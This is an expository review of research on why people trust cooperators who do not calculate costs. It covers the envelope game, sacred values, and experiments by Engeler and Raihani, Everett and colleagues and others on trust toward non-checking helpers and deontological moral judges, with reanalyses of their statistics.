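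Not looking also fails to protect people against a temptation they can't help noticing. *The function of love* (Gelbart, Walter and colleagues, 2025) quotes Frank's example of a wife who married her husband only because he was the best match available. Frank suggests that she would soon leave if the actor Tom Selleck bought the house next door and let it be known that he was single. Even if she never went looking for him, someone else has, in the terms of the game, opened her envelope and shown her the 12. Not looking can no longer keep her at home, though love might if it works as Frank thinks.

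### When calculation should bother people

If the envelope game is right, people shouldn't object to all calculation. Bob has no reason to mind Ann looking if the relationship is worth more to her than the highest temptation, because she will cooperate anyway. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who could cut you out of a deal but would gain little compared with what the partnership is worth. Bob also has no reason to mind if a defection does him little harm. If he lost 3 instead of 5 in the repeated game, the relationship would still be worth 0.2 a round to him even if Ann looked and sometimes defected. This may be why people want a boyfriend or girlfriend to have principles but, as Hoffman and colleagues remark in their slides, don't much need a drinking companion to have them.

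Whether Bob should distrust Ann for calculating also depends on what she calculates. The envelope contains her own gain from defecting, whereas learning how much Bob would suffer gives her no new reason to let him down and may help her serve him better. So under the model, voters should welcome a leader who counts war deaths but distrust one who counts votes. A politician who takes up gay marriage only once it is popular has shown that he counts votes. Hoffman and colleagues point out that women's rights campaigners then have reason to distrust him too, even if he has always supported them, because he might stop when it suits him.

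The two kinds of question can be hard to tell apart. If Ann is most tempted when Bob has the most to lose, she also learns about her own temptation by asking about his losses. The model has only two players, so it can't be used to judge an impartial helper, who also considers what strangers stand to lose.

In another version of the model by Hoffman and colleagues, Ann can look to see how likely she is to meet Bob again. If Bob trusts only people who don't look, Ann will sometimes cooperate with him even when they will never meet again. This would help explain why people are honest with strangers, and why it seems shabby to do the right thing only after asking whether anyone will find out.

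### Prices people refuse to consider

Most people treat some things, such as love, honour and human life, as too important to trade for money. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls these sacred values, and he found that people condemn someone for even considering such a trade. They judge the person more harshly the longer that person thinks about it, even if the person finally refuses.

The envelope game offers an explanation for why even considering some trade-offs is taboo. A parent who considers an offer for their child and turns it down has shown that a higher offer might succeed. Hoffman and colleagues predict that such taboos will be most common where temptations are rare but large and giving in does great harm. Their examples are selling a child, betraying a country and sleeping with someone for a million dollars. They concede that nobody has yet shown that taboo trade-offs generally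 fit this description.

They also conclude that laws forbidding certain trade-offs, including bans on euthanasia, are bad for society, because politicians who refuse to consider a trade-off gain a reputation for being trustworthy while the resulting policy harms the public. The model alone can't establish this, since it leaves out other reasons for these laws, such as the fear that relatives will pressure sick people.

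People's reactions may also conflict with the distinction between one's own costs and other people's. A health official has nothing personal to gain by asking whether the money for an expensive treatment would save more lives elsewhere. By the reasoning about leaders and war deaths, people should welcome the question. If they recoil from it, they may be judging an official who is only trying to spend the money well by a rule that makes sense for corruptible ones, or they may object to something the model leaves out.

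Prenuptial agreements are a milder case. Suggesting one shows that a person has thought about what a divorce would cost, so it can damage a relationship even if the terms are fair. Hoffman and colleagues also argue that because love makes people miss other opportunities, their partners have to compensate by investing more in the relationship. This might explain why people avoid the devotion of someone they don't want to be with, which would otherwise seem like a gift.

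### Anger as punishing without looking

The same reasoning applies to threats. If Jones asks what a day in court would cost before he decides whether to press charges, Smith learns that Jones's threat depends on the answer. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that anger stops people from considering what they will lose by punishing someone, and so deters others from wronging them.

The closest test of whether people admire unreflective punishment examined whether punishers looked at opposing arguments, rather than at the cost of punishing. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* (Jordan and Kteily, 2023) reports four studies with a total of 10,343 Americans. Some participants could sign a real petition, such as one calling for a professor's dismissal over comments that it described as racist. They could first read articles arguing the other side. Others then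 rated them and decided how much money to share with them.

In the first study, people thought better of those who signed, but they preferred signers who had spent more time on opposing views. Democrats rated the less reflective signers about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale, and Republicans about 5 points lower. Both groups saw these signers as more loyal to the cause, but less fair and less competent.

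This is consistent with the idea that anger is punishing without looking, because the signers were checking whether the target deserved punishment, not what they themselves would lose by punishing. If anything, it fits the prediction that people welcome attention to what an action will do to others. But anger often stops people from considering either question. If Jones were angry and never wondered whether Smith was the thief, he would deter theft well but might punish an innocent neighbour.

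### Looking in secret

The envelope game depends on Bob noticing when Ann looks. Hoffman and colleagues think this is realistic because people who deliberate ask questions and take longer to answer. Their pupils widen, their hearts beat faster, and they sometimes blush or stammer.

Bob doesn't have to notice every time Ann looks. Suppose she looks in every round of the repeated game and defects only when the temptation is high. With the original payoffs, she earns less this way than by cooperating without looking if Bob has more than a 44 percent chance of catching each look. False alarms are more dangerous than missed looks. If Bob wrongly thinks Ann has looked, and leaves, in more than about 6 percent of rounds, the relationship is worth less than 4 to her, and she does better by defecting at once. People hesitate for many reasons, including tiredness and surprise, so a suspicious Bob could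 easily drive away a partner who never looked.

A calculating person could also work out in advance whether helping is worthwhile and then say yes immediately, and Bob would mistake the quick answer for a generous one. This model therefore has a problem with mimics, as Frank's does, though here the mimic hides a calculation instead of faking a feeling. Mimics would be easier to detect if deliberation left a record, as it does when some AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer. *To know or not to know?* (2015) uses a laboratory version of the game to examine a separate question, whether people who look really are more selfish.

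### Whether love fits the model

Hoffman and colleagues present love as a case of cooperating without looking at the cost. Shakespeare's Juliet turns down Paris, the more suitable match, because she loves Romeo. But the researchers admit that nobody has shown that people can't evolve or learn to display love while checking the costs.

*Can Strategic Ignorance Explain the Evolution of Love?* (2019) presents a more detailed model of romance, in which evolution favours people who keep looking for other partners and let their own partner do the same, unless being rejected by a partner who looks is extremely harmful. It concludes that something other than strategic ignorance must explain the origins of love.

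The envelope game also implies that love should respond to lasting changes in a person's alternatives but not to a single tempting offer. For example, someone might fall out of love after becoming unexpectedly successful. Gelbart and colleagues estimated how well people's partners matched their preferences compared with other potential partners. In all 44 countries they studied, people whose partners compared well reported more love. They also surveyed 166 American couples twice, about a year apart, and found that love tended to fall when a partner compared less well with the alternatives than before.

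They count this against Frank, since a feeling meant to help people resist temptation shouldn't weaken as temptation grows. They suggest that love instead protects couples by discouraging rivals. In a further study, single people said they would be less interested in someone who did loving things for another person, and the more love an action showed, the more it put them off.

The results are easier to reconcile with the envelope game, because Ann knows the general odds even when she keeps the envelope shut. They don't show that people in love avoid looking, though. Better evidence comes from a 2008 experiment by Jon Maner and colleagues, which Gelbart and colleagues cite. People prompted to feel love paid less attention to photographs of attractive members of the opposite sex. But the experimenters needed a computer task to detect the difference, which a partner would have to notice unaided.

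## Experiments on helpers who check what helping will cost them

In the envelope game, Ann leaves the envelope shut because Bob will end the relationship if she opens it. Experimenters can use real money in a similar situation to test whether people check the cost less often when someone is watching, whether observers trust non-checkers more, and whether non-checkers are more trustworthy. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, observers might distrust people who check the cost even if they are as reliable as everyone else.

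Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) ran two experiments, reported in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, in which participants could pay to help someone and then played a trust game with an observer. Some participants knew that the observer would learn how they had made the decision as well as what they had decided. In one experiment, participants chose whether to find out the exact cost of helping. In the other, the experimenters timed how long they took to decide whether to help. In both, people were more likely to help without calculating when the observer would know about it. Observers trusted these people more, and they were in fact more trustworthy.

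If people check the cost of helping less when they are observed, they probably care how checking looks. They might also skip checking to save effort, but that saves as much effort when nobody is watching, so it wouldn't explain the difference.

### A repeat with 13,000 people

In *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, Engeler and Raihani (2024) repeated the cost-checking experiment and added others about punishment. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted their plan before they collected any data. The 13,073 participants, all from the UK, each took part online in one of five experiments.

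In the helping experiment, a player was told that someone had sent 10p to a partner in a trust game and got nothing back, which left the partner with 30p. Both people were fictitious. The player had 10p and could give the sender 15p, knowing that this would cost between nothing and 10p. Before deciding, the player could check the exact cost, which was always 5p.

The player then played a trust game with an observer, who was the sender and started with 10p. Observers stated in advance how much they would send to each kind of player, such as one who had helped without checking.

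When observers couldn't see whether players had checked the cost of helping, 78 percent of players checked. When observers could see, 69 percent did. The share who didn't check therefore rose from 22 to 31 percent, so nearly three in ten of those who didn't check in front of an observer would have checked in private.

In the envelope game, it would do no harm if a player avoided looking just for show, because she still couldn't act on what she hadn't seen. But in these experiments, the trust game comes afterwards and presents a new temptation that the player can see. Observers can only treat the earlier decision as a sign of character, and that sign is misleading if the player avoided checking for show.

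People seem to discount kindness that might be for show. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, had participants choose between a generous and a mean split of money. Only some knew that a trust game would follow and that their choice might matter in it. A generous choice won more trust if the person making it hadn't known this and if the observer could be sure the choice was real. Mean participants lied about their choice when they could, and were then untrustworthy in the game.

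### How much trust not checking earned

Engeler and Raihani's observers sent 63.4 percent of their money to helpers who hadn't checked the cost and 60.6 percent to helpers who had. This difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). If observers didn't care about checking, a difference at least this large would appear about 13 percent of the time. Among the 306 observers who got at least seven of the eight comprehension questions right, the figures were 68.3 and 62.7 percent, and the difference was significant (p = 0.04). It makes sense to give more weight to people who understood the game, but they were fewer than half of the observers, and their result only just passed the usual threshold of 0.05.

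A second, Bayesian analysis was more favourable, giving a Bayes factor of 6 even in the full sample. The data were six times as likely if checking made a difference as if it made none. Engeler and Raihani count anything above 3 as weak evidence, but they had decided beforehand to rely mainly on the conventional test.

The Bayesian analysis must have used information that the conventional test didn't, because the researchers' expectations can't explain why the two analyses disagree. A Bayes factor depends partly on how large an effect the researchers expect, and they based their expectations on the 2016 results. But the conventional test gave a *t* statistic of 1.52, and for a result of that size the Bayes factor can't be more than about exp(1.52²/2), or 3.2, whatever effect they expected.

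That information was probably which answers came from the same person. Every observer said how much they would send to both kinds of helper, and some people send a lot to everybody while others send little. The Bayesian model allowed for these personal differences, so in effect it compared each observer's two answers with each other. Engeler and Raihani planned for the conventional test to take account of this too, but the published result looks as if it didn't. The two sets of answers had standard deviations of 34.2 and 33.3 points. If they had come from separate groups of 653 people, the standard error of the difference would be

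√((34.2² + 33.3²)/653) ≈ 1.87

and dividing the difference of 2.83 points by 1.87 gives 1.51, almost exactly the published figure. If the test had compared each person's answers, the same difference would have been significant provided the correlation between them was above about 0.4. That seems likely, since people who are generous to one helper will usually be generous to another. The evidence that observers prefer non-checkers is therefore probably stronger than the conventional test suggests, but the preference is still small.

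### What the non-checkers gave back

Helpers who hadn't checked the cost of helping returned 48.7 percent of what they received, compared with 43.5 percent for those who had. This difference is much clearer (p < 0.001, with a Bayes factor of 97), although Engeler and Raihani called the comparison exploratory because they couldn't know in advance how many people would help.

So the calculating helpers were a little less trustworthy, but observers would still gain on average by trusting them. The experimenters tripled the money an observer sent, so the observer broke even if the helper returned a third of the tripled sum. An observer who sent all 10p would get back 14.6p on average from a helper who hadn't checked the cost and 13.1p from one who had, so someone who cared only about money should have sent everything to both.

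Whether a player had helped was a far better guide to how much they would return. Players who checked the cost and then refused to help returned 21.3 percent, and those who refused without checking returned 15.7 percent. An observer who sent 10p would have got back about 6p from the first group and 5p from the second. Observers seem to have understood this, because they sent non-helpers less than half as much as helpers. Not checking may even be a bad sign in someone who refuses, since helping might have been free. The difference between the two kinds of non-helper could be due to chance, but not checking was clearly a better sign in helpers than in non-helpers.

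Helpers didn't earn more by leaving the cost unchecked. On average, helpers who hadn't checked received 19.0p after the observers' money was tripled, and kept 9.7p of it. Those who had checked received 18.2p and kept 10.3p. Observers trusted the checkers with slightly less money, but the checkers more than made up for it by returning less.

### The replication that failed

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 experiments that a leading journal had published between 2015 and 2018. They first asked 162 social scientists to bet on which of 41 results would replicate. They then retested the 12 the bettors thought most likely to replicate, the 12 they thought least likely, and two chosen at random from the rest, one of them from Jordan and colleagues.

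The original result came from 735 observations. The new test used 1,826 and found no significant effect, and its estimate differed from the original by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.039). Across all 12 failed replications, the effects averaged 3 to 5 percent of their original size.

Holzmeister and colleagues retested one result from each paper and warn that the outcome may not apply to that paper's other results. But they identify the chosen results only in a supplementary table and otherwise call each replication by the original paper's name, so readers can easily mistake one failed replication for a failure of all three findings. In FORRT's online atlas of replications, the page on *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* lists one replication, which failed, but not the much larger study by Engeler and Raihani, who found differences in the same direction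 as all three original findings for helpers.

### When nearly everyone looks

The experiment in *To know or not to know?*, which had 1,088 participants, gives a different reason for doubt. American participants chose between a fair option, which paid them and another person 20 cents each, and a selfish one, which paid them 30 cents and the other person 10. Some knew which option was fair but not the amounts, which they could look at before choosing. Other participants guessed what the choosers would do and earned 20 cents for a correct guess.

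Of the people who chose to look at the amounts, 50.9 percent took the selfish option, but 73.8 percent of the people guessing expected them to. People who looked were no more selfish than people whom the experimenters had told the amounts. The guesses were accurate for that group, and also for people who chose not to look or didn't have the option.

Knowing whether someone looked could hardly have helped predict their choice here, because about 90 percent of people looked. Even if everyone who didn't look had chosen the fair option, the share of selfish choices would have been 46 percent overall, compared with 51 percent among those who looked. People who looked also learned how much the other person stood to lose, which a considerate person might want to know. Those who didn't look were no more generous than average, although a real difference would have been hard to detect in such a small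 group.

People in this experiment gave too much weight to someone's decision to look, while Engeler and Raihani's observers, if anything, gave it too little. Those observers sent non-checking helpers 2.8 points more than helpers who checked, but the non-checking helpers returned 5.2 points more. The difference between the studies may be because Engeler and Raihani's observers already knew whether the player had helped, whereas the people guessing here didn't know what the other person would choose. Looking may matter most when people have little other information. That would fit poorly with the envelope game, which Hoffman and colleagues used to explain why looking matters even when the person then cooperates.

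### Quick decisions

People can see how long a decision takes, even though they often can't see what someone has looked up. In *How quick decisions illuminate moral character* (2013), Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro found that people thought better of someone who did the right thing quickly rather than slowly, and worse of someone who did wrong quickly rather than slowly. A fast decision suggests that the person felt little conflict, which is reassuring only if the decision was good.

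Levine and colleagues (2018) examined a related sign, whether someone relies on emotion or reason. In prisoner's dilemmas, people expected more cooperation from partners who relied on emotion, and they were generally right. Their study is closer to Frank's theory than the cost-checking experiments are, because it concerns emotion directly.

The evidence that people are cooperative by instinct and become selfish when they stop to think is weaker than it first seemed. In a well-known 2012 experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, people who had to decide quickly gave 8.6 percentage points more to a common project than people who had to wait. When 21 laboratories repeated the experiment for *Registered Replication Report* (2017), the hurried group gave 0.37 percentage points less than the others.

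About two-thirds of the people in the hurried group missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who had broken the time rules, as the 2012 paper had done, the hurried group appeared to give 10.4 points more than the group made to wait. Leaving people out can create such a difference even if hurrying has no effect. Suppose 40 percent of people decide quickly and give 70 percent of their money, while the rest decide slowly and give 50 percent. Both groups then give 58 percent on average. If the researchers drop everyone who misses the deadline, only the quick, generous people remain in the hurried group, and it seems to give 12 points more.

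So hurrying people probably doesn't make them cooperate, and demanding an instant answer probably won't make a partner more loyal. But speed could still be a useful sign of generosity. If generous people tend to decide quickly, Bob can learn something about Ann from how fast she decides, whether or not haste makes people generous. The results from people who met the deadline fit that possibility, but those people may also have differed in other ways, such as how fast they read.

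### Why punishers are different

Engeler and Raihani's other experiments used the same design to study punishment, and to study checking how an action would affect someone else. A punisher could pay to take 15p from the cheat. The table covers the four experiments in which players could check something. The amounts sent and returned are for players who helped or punished.

| What players could check | Checked when hidden / observable | Sent to non-checkers / checkers | Returned by non-checkers / checkers |
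|---|---|---|---|
| Own cost of helping | 78% / 69% | 63.4% / 60.6% | 48.7% / 43.5% |
| Own cost of punishing | 67% / 54% | 48.8% / 51.5% | 46.1% / 43.8% |
| Benefit to the victim | 83% / 78% | 63.1% / 61.5% | 48.2% / 45.4% |
| Harm to the cheat | 75% / 64% | 45.5% / 48.5% | 38.5% / 40.0% |

(The checking rates in the last row are for players with the best comprehension. In the full sample, being observed made no significant difference.)

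As with helping, people checked the cost of punishing less often when they were observed. In a fifth experiment, where everyone knew the cost and the researchers timed the decision, people also decided about 8 percent faster when observed. But punishing quickly or without checking the cost didn't make observers trust them more. Observers sent slightly more to punishers who had checked the cost or taken their time, though neither difference was significant. Punishers who calculated also didn't return significantly less. This comparison is less precise than the one for helpers, because only 39 percent of players punished, whereas 84 percent helped.

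A person who hesitates to help is probably thinking about the cost, but a person who hesitates to punish may not want to hurt anyone. Someone who punishes quickly may be principled or may enjoy punishing. Players who decided not to punish provide some evidence for this. Those who hadn't checked the cost returned 42.5 percent, compared with 38.5 percent for those who had, perhaps because someone who won't punish even when it might be free dislikes doing harm. Jordan and Kteily's petition experiments showed a similar preference for care over zeal.

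These results count against the idea that punishing without hesitation shows general trustworthiness. They are weaker evidence against Frank's account of indignation, because Smith needs to know whether Jones will press charges, not whether he would return money in a trust game. An angry man might deter thieves very well even if he would be a poor business partner.

Under the envelope game, people shouldn't object to someone checking how an action affects others. Observers didn't clearly object, since the differences in the last two rows of the table weren't significant by the conventional test. A possible reason comes from a model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, in which contributing to a group wins trust because it shows a willingness to bear costs, regardless of how much others benefit. Observers who think this way would learn little from whether someone had asked about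 the benefit.

The players seem to have thought otherwise. Engeler and Raihani expected them to check the harm to the cheat more often when observed, to show that they took it seriously, but the players with the best comprehension checked less often. People may have learned that asking questions before acting looks bad, and applied this even where asking would do them no harm.

### Which link is best supported

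The best-supported finding is that people check their own costs less when others can see them checking. Jordan and colleagues found this in both of their experiments, and Engeler and Raihani found it for both helping and punishing, with Bayes factors of 71 and nearly 7,000. If this was the result that Holzmeister and colleagues failed to replicate, the finding has less support, but the later evidence is still strong. It is mainly evidence about what people think will impress others, and the punishers were apparently wrong about that.

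Moderate evidence suggests that helpers who don't check are more trustworthy. The difference was clear in the largest experiment, but it was only 5 points. In *To know or not to know?*, people who looked at the amounts were no more selfish than those who already knew them. The evidence that observers reward not checking is weakest for helpers and missing for punishers. This matters for the envelope game because sending 3 points less is a much milder response than ending the relationship.

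But Engeler and Raihani's observers each dealt with one player and couldn't look for a better one. When people can choose between partners, a slight preference can have a large effect, as it did for the snake that took whichever bird had the longer tail. If the same observers had to choose between two helpers who differed only in whether they had checked the cost, a preference worth less than a third of a penny might be enough to make them choose the non-checker nearly every time.

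## Experiments on helpers who act from impartial principle

The people in those experiments who checked how much they would have to give up to help were considering their own interests, whereas an impartial helper may let a partner down because somebody else needs help more. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who steals your new laptop, sells it and gives the money to a charity that saves children's lives. If only results matter, the theft may be right even if the thief had promised to respect your property. Theorists of partner choice therefore expect people to avoid partners who think this way, even unselfish ones.

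Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, explain why people might prefer partners who follow fixed rules. Someone who thinks stealing is always wrong seems less likely to steal from you than someone who thinks it depends on the consequences. A person who can't bear to hurt one stranger to save several others may also have the kind of feelings that, on Frank's theory, make promises credible. Professing a fixed rule is also risky for a cheat, because anyone who says lying is always wrong looks like a hypocrite after a single lie, whereas someone who says it depends on the circumstances can usually claim that the circumstances justified it.

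They also cite the envelope game as support, but the temptation in that game is a private gain, which an impartial helper may not have.

### Pushing a stranger off a footbridge

Most of the experiments use a well-known dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Adam is on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large stranger, and can save the workers only by pushing the stranger into the trolley's path. Participants read what another person thought Adam should do. A "refuser" said killing is wrong even if it has good consequences, and an "approver" said it is better to save five lives than one. Psychologists call the refuser's answer deontological, meaning it rests on duties rather than results, and the approver's answer consequentialist or utilitarian.

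It isn't obvious that people should prefer the refuser, who won't push one person off a footbridge to save five others. If you were equally likely to be any of the six, you would have five chances in six of surviving with an approver in charge, and one in six with a refuser. But you are more likely to be standing on the bridge next to a friend than next to a stranger, which is a reason to want friends who would refuse.

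In one of the 2016 studies, 219 Americans imagined playing a trust game with a refuser and with an approver. They sent the refuser 63 percent of their money and the approver 40 percent, and expected the refuser to return 43 percent of the amount received and the approver 24 percent. Eighty percent preferred the refuser as a partner. No real money was at stake, and because participants saw both people, they could have guessed what the experimenters expected. Everett and colleagues therefore had another 144 people play for real money with only one partner each. These participants sent refusers 59 percent and approvers 40 percent.

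Participants who favoured pushing the stranger didn't send significantly more to either partner. In the hypothetical game, they even expected the refuser to return more. But only about 60 participants favoured pushing, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

Refusers had a smaller advantage when Adam could drop the stranger through a trapdoor by flipping a switch. In that version, participants sent refusers 67 percent and approvers 56 percent. A dislike of people who would use physical force may therefore explain some of the original gap, though not all of it. When approvers said that they had found the decision very difficult, participants judged them less harshly and ranked them higher as possible partners, but didn't send them significantly more money.

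In two other dilemmas, refusers had no advantage. When Adam could save the five workers by diverting the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one worker, participants sent 53 percent to refusers and 59 percent to approvers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Everett and colleagues suggest that people object to using someone as a tool. Adam needs the large stranger's body to stop the trolley, whereas the worker's death on the side track is a side effect.

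The other dilemma concerned a trapped soldier who begs his leader not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. Participants sent 64 percent to someone who approved of killing him and 51 percent to someone who refused. In a follow-up with 454 people, the soldier asked either to die or to live. Participants sent more money to people who would do what he asked, and the reason those people gave made no difference to the amount. So people don't seem to reward others for following inflexible rules for their own sake. They may prefer someone who would respect their wishes if they were in the soldier's position.

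### Helping strangers instead of family

Being willing to harm one person to save several is different from caring about strangers as much as one's family. Someone could refuse to push a person off a bridge to save several others and still give most of their money to strangers. Everett, Faber and their colleagues separated the two in four studies with 2,086 participants in total. In one of their stories, a woman can give $500 to her grandson to fix his car or to a charity that provides polio vaccinations in poor countries. In another, she can spend time with her mother or help build houses for strangers.

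Participants in the first study rated a woman who made such a choice, and those in the other studies rated a person who had said what she should do. The table gives the average ratings for four roles on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating for the person who favoured family is listed first.

| Role | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 6.1 / 5.1 | 5.4 / 4.8 | 5.4 / 4.9 | 5.4 / 4.5 |
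| Spouse | 6.1 / 4.9 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 5.3 / 4.6 | 5.3 / 4.3 |
| Boss | 5.3 / 5.3 | 4.8 / 4.7 | 5.0 / 4.7 | 4.9 / 4.7 |
| Political leader | 4.5 / 5.1 | 4.1 / 4.5 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 4.2 / 4.4 |

In all four studies, people thought the impartial helper would make a worse friend and spouse. In the first two, they thought the impartial helper would make a better political leader, but there was no significant difference in the last two. Everett and colleagues suspect that people want a leader who is impartial among citizens but still puts their own country first, though these studies didn't test that.

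People's doubts about impartial friends didn't affect how they played games for money. In the second study, participants sent their partner about 18.5 of their 30 cents whether the partner favoured family or strangers. In the third, 71 percent cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma with a partner who favoured family, and 72 percent with one who favoured strangers. Fewer people cooperated with partners who approved of a harmful sacrifice (57 percent) than with partners who refused to (73 percent).

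Everett and colleagues concede that the results for impartial helpers are a problem for the partner-choice explanation. In an anonymous game, the participant is a stranger to their partner, so an impartial partner should be a good one. Participants seem to have understood this, because they expected impartial partners to return slightly more (38 percent against 33). But they were not more willing to trust these partners, as they should have been if they cared only about money.

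The fourth study may help explain why people treat the two kinds of consequentialist so differently. Participants thought strategic motives had influenced approvers of a harmful sacrifice far more than refusers (5.4 against 2.4 on a 7-point scale). They saw little such difference between impartial helpers and those who favoured family, and they thought the impartial helpers were more altruistic. So people may suspect that an approver would also calculate for selfish ends, while seeing an impartial helper as kind but unlikely to favour them. This is only a guess, because a strategic motive need not be selfish, and participants thought approvers were as altruistic as refusers.

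Other researchers have found a similar dislike of impartiality when family or friends lose out. *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (Hughes, 2017) used life-or-death and everyday situations. Participants thought less of people who acted impartially than of those who favoured someone close to them, apparently because they inferred that the impartial people had less empathy and compassion. A strong enough justification could excuse someone for neglecting a relationship.

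Coldness can't be the whole explanation, though. Participants in the first of the 2018 studies thought the impartial helper was colder, but the other three studies found no significant difference in warmth. People still expected the impartial helper to be a worse friend, and in every study they rated the helper about 1.5 to 1.9 points lower on loyalty.

McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) showed in *What We Owe to Family* that helping a stranger can raise or lower trust. Participants thought someone who helped a stranger was more moral and trustworthy than someone who helped a relative, presumably because people have no special duty to help strangers. But when the helper had to choose between the two, participants thought better of someone who chose the relative. This fits the commitment theory well, since people object to a partner's generosity to strangers only when it leaves someone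 with a prior claim without help.

### Whether refusers deserve more trust

Bostyn and Roets (2017) repeated the 2016 trust experiment in *Trust, trolleys and social dilemmas*. FORRT's page on *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists this as a successful replication and quotes their conclusion that people trust deontologists more than consequentialists. In the second of the 2018 studies, though, participants sent refusers more money when the dilemma was about killing lab assistants to find a vaccine, but not when it was about the footbridge. Everett and colleagues think their online participants had seen the footbridge dilemma too often.

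Bostyn and Roets also found that refusers were no more trustworthy than approvers in a hypothetical trust game, although people expected them to be. But refusers cooperated more in a hypothetical public goods game, in which four people decide how much to contribute to a common project.

Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, used real money. Senders could pass on 20 cents or nothing, and the experimenters tripled whatever they passed. On average, senders passed on 69.2 percent of the money when paired with refusers and 57.7 percent when paired with approvers. Refusers returned 33.2 percent of the tripled money and approvers returned 34.4 percent. A sender who passed on 20 cents therefore got back about 19.9 cents from a refuser and 20.6 from an approver, so passing on the money made almost no difference to the sender's earnings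 in either case.

A 2019 *Correction* to one of the paper's graphs confirms these averages, but they don't match the published test of the senders' choices, which reports p = 0.004. With groups of 85 and 83 senders who could only send all or nothing, a difference of at least 11.5 points would appear by chance about 12 percent of the time. The evidence that people trust refusers more therefore comes mainly from the other experiments.

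The finding that refusers are no more trustworthy is also imprecise. Only 72 people played as receivers, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points in either direction. The experiment could easily have missed a difference as large as the 5 points that Engeler and Raihani found between helpers who had checked the cost and those who hadn't.

Capraro and colleagues ran another study in which people could give part of their 20 cents to a stranger who could not repay them. Refusers gave 22 percent on average and approvers gave 24 percent. Other participants' guesses averaged 24 percent for approvers, which was accurate, and 30 percent for refusers, which was too high.

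The 2018 studies also provide evidence about behaviour, because participants gave their own view of a moral dilemma before they played the prisoner's dilemma. The table combines the dilemmas about harm with those about family.

| Participant's own view | Cooperated with a non-consequentialist partner | Cooperated with a consequentialist partner |
|---|---|---|
| Non-consequentialist | 73% | 55% |
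| Consequentialist | 72% | 81% |

Consequentialist and non-consequentialist participants cooperated about equally often with a partner who had refused the sacrifice or favoured family. The main difference was that non-consequentialists often defected against partners who had taken the consequentialist view. In this game, someone who wanted a cooperative partner and didn't know the partner's opinions had no reason to prefer a non-consequentialist.

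An opinion about an imaginary trolley is probably weak evidence of character, because giving it requires no sacrifice. Someone who gives something up to do a friend a favour shows more clearly how much they value that friend. *The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) found that people's answers to moral dilemmas depend partly on how they want to appear. An untrustworthy person could therefore gain trust just by saying they would refuse to push a stranger in front of the trolley.

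Refusers may still be more loyal to their friends. All these games were between strangers, and Everett and colleagues point out that deontological ethics emphasises duties to people one is close to. Such loyalty could justify people's greater trust in refusers, but testing for it would require an experiment with real friends.

### Trusting people who agree

In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) argue that people mostly trust those who share their moral views. They had 930 participants consider versions of a story about a military hospital. Gas is leaking into a room of patients, and a doctor can have it vented into another room, where it will harm a soldier. The versions differed in details such as whether the gas was lethal and whether it threatened three patients or ten. Participants decided how many of 10 credits to send to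 each of eight supposed partners, four of whom approved of harming the soldier and four of whom didn't.

Participants who favoured harming the soldier sent about 2.7 more credits to approvers than to refusers, while those who opposed it sent about 1.5 fewer. Since most participants favoured it, approvers received more overall. The details of the story mattered much less. Of these, the number of patients mattered most, changing the approvers' advantage by about half a credit. Whether the harm to the soldier was a means of saving the patients or a side effect made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that people mainly distrust those who would use others as tools.

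Bostyn and colleagues may have overestimated the importance of agreement, because participants gave their own opinion of each case only after deciding how much to trust the partner, and some may have adjusted their opinion to match that decision. The study also used a single basic story, but a pilot study found the same pattern for the footbridge dilemma and for a dilemma about flooding a small town to save a larger one.

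The 2016 results fit this explanation better than they first seem to. The table compares how many participants rejected the sacrifice with how many preferred a partner who refused to make it.

| Dilemma | Rejected the sacrifice | Preferred a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, hypothetical game | 73% | 80% |
| Footbridge, real money | 72% | 74% |
| Footbridge, larger repeat | 70% | 70% |
| Trapdoor | 61% | 65% |
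| Side track | 28% | 36% |
| Trapped soldier | 25% | 41% |

If everyone had chosen the partner who agreed with them, the two columns would be identical. They are close in most cases, but the second is never lower, and it is 16 points higher for the soldier. The simplest explanation is that most people prefer partners who agree with them and some also prefer refusers in general. In the hypothetical footbridge game, 35 percent of those who saw nothing wrong with pushing the stranger preferred a refuser, while 6 percent of those who thought it very wrong preferred an approver. Everett and colleagues proposed a similar combination of motives in 2016.

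Someone who shares your view of what to do in a crisis is more likely to do what you would want, so people who trust those who agree with them may still be looking for a reliable partner.

### Warmth, harm and reliability

Participants in *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* also associated people who refused to sacrifice someone with warmth, and people who approved of the sacrifice with competence. Their perceived warmth could explain why people want refusers as friends, but the 2018 studies show that people can think an impartial helper is warm and still not want to marry them.

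A general dislike of harm explains even less. The approver is willing to cause a death in all of the 2016 dilemmas, yet participants sent approvers more money in the case of the trapped soldier. A dislike of harming people without their consent would fit the soldier's case better. But it wouldn't explain the side-track case, where the worker hasn't agreed to die and participants still didn't penalize approvers for being willing to sacrifice him.

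In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked Molly Crockett, who worked on both the 2016 and 2018 papers, whether people are wired to like those who take a deontological position or those who are trustworthy, since these aren't the same. Crockett answered that we can't see inside other people's heads, so we judge how trustworthy they are from what they say and do, including whether they hold to hard-and-fast rules. On this view, people value rule-following as evidence of reliability, so they should welcome an approver they know to be reliable as much as a refuser.

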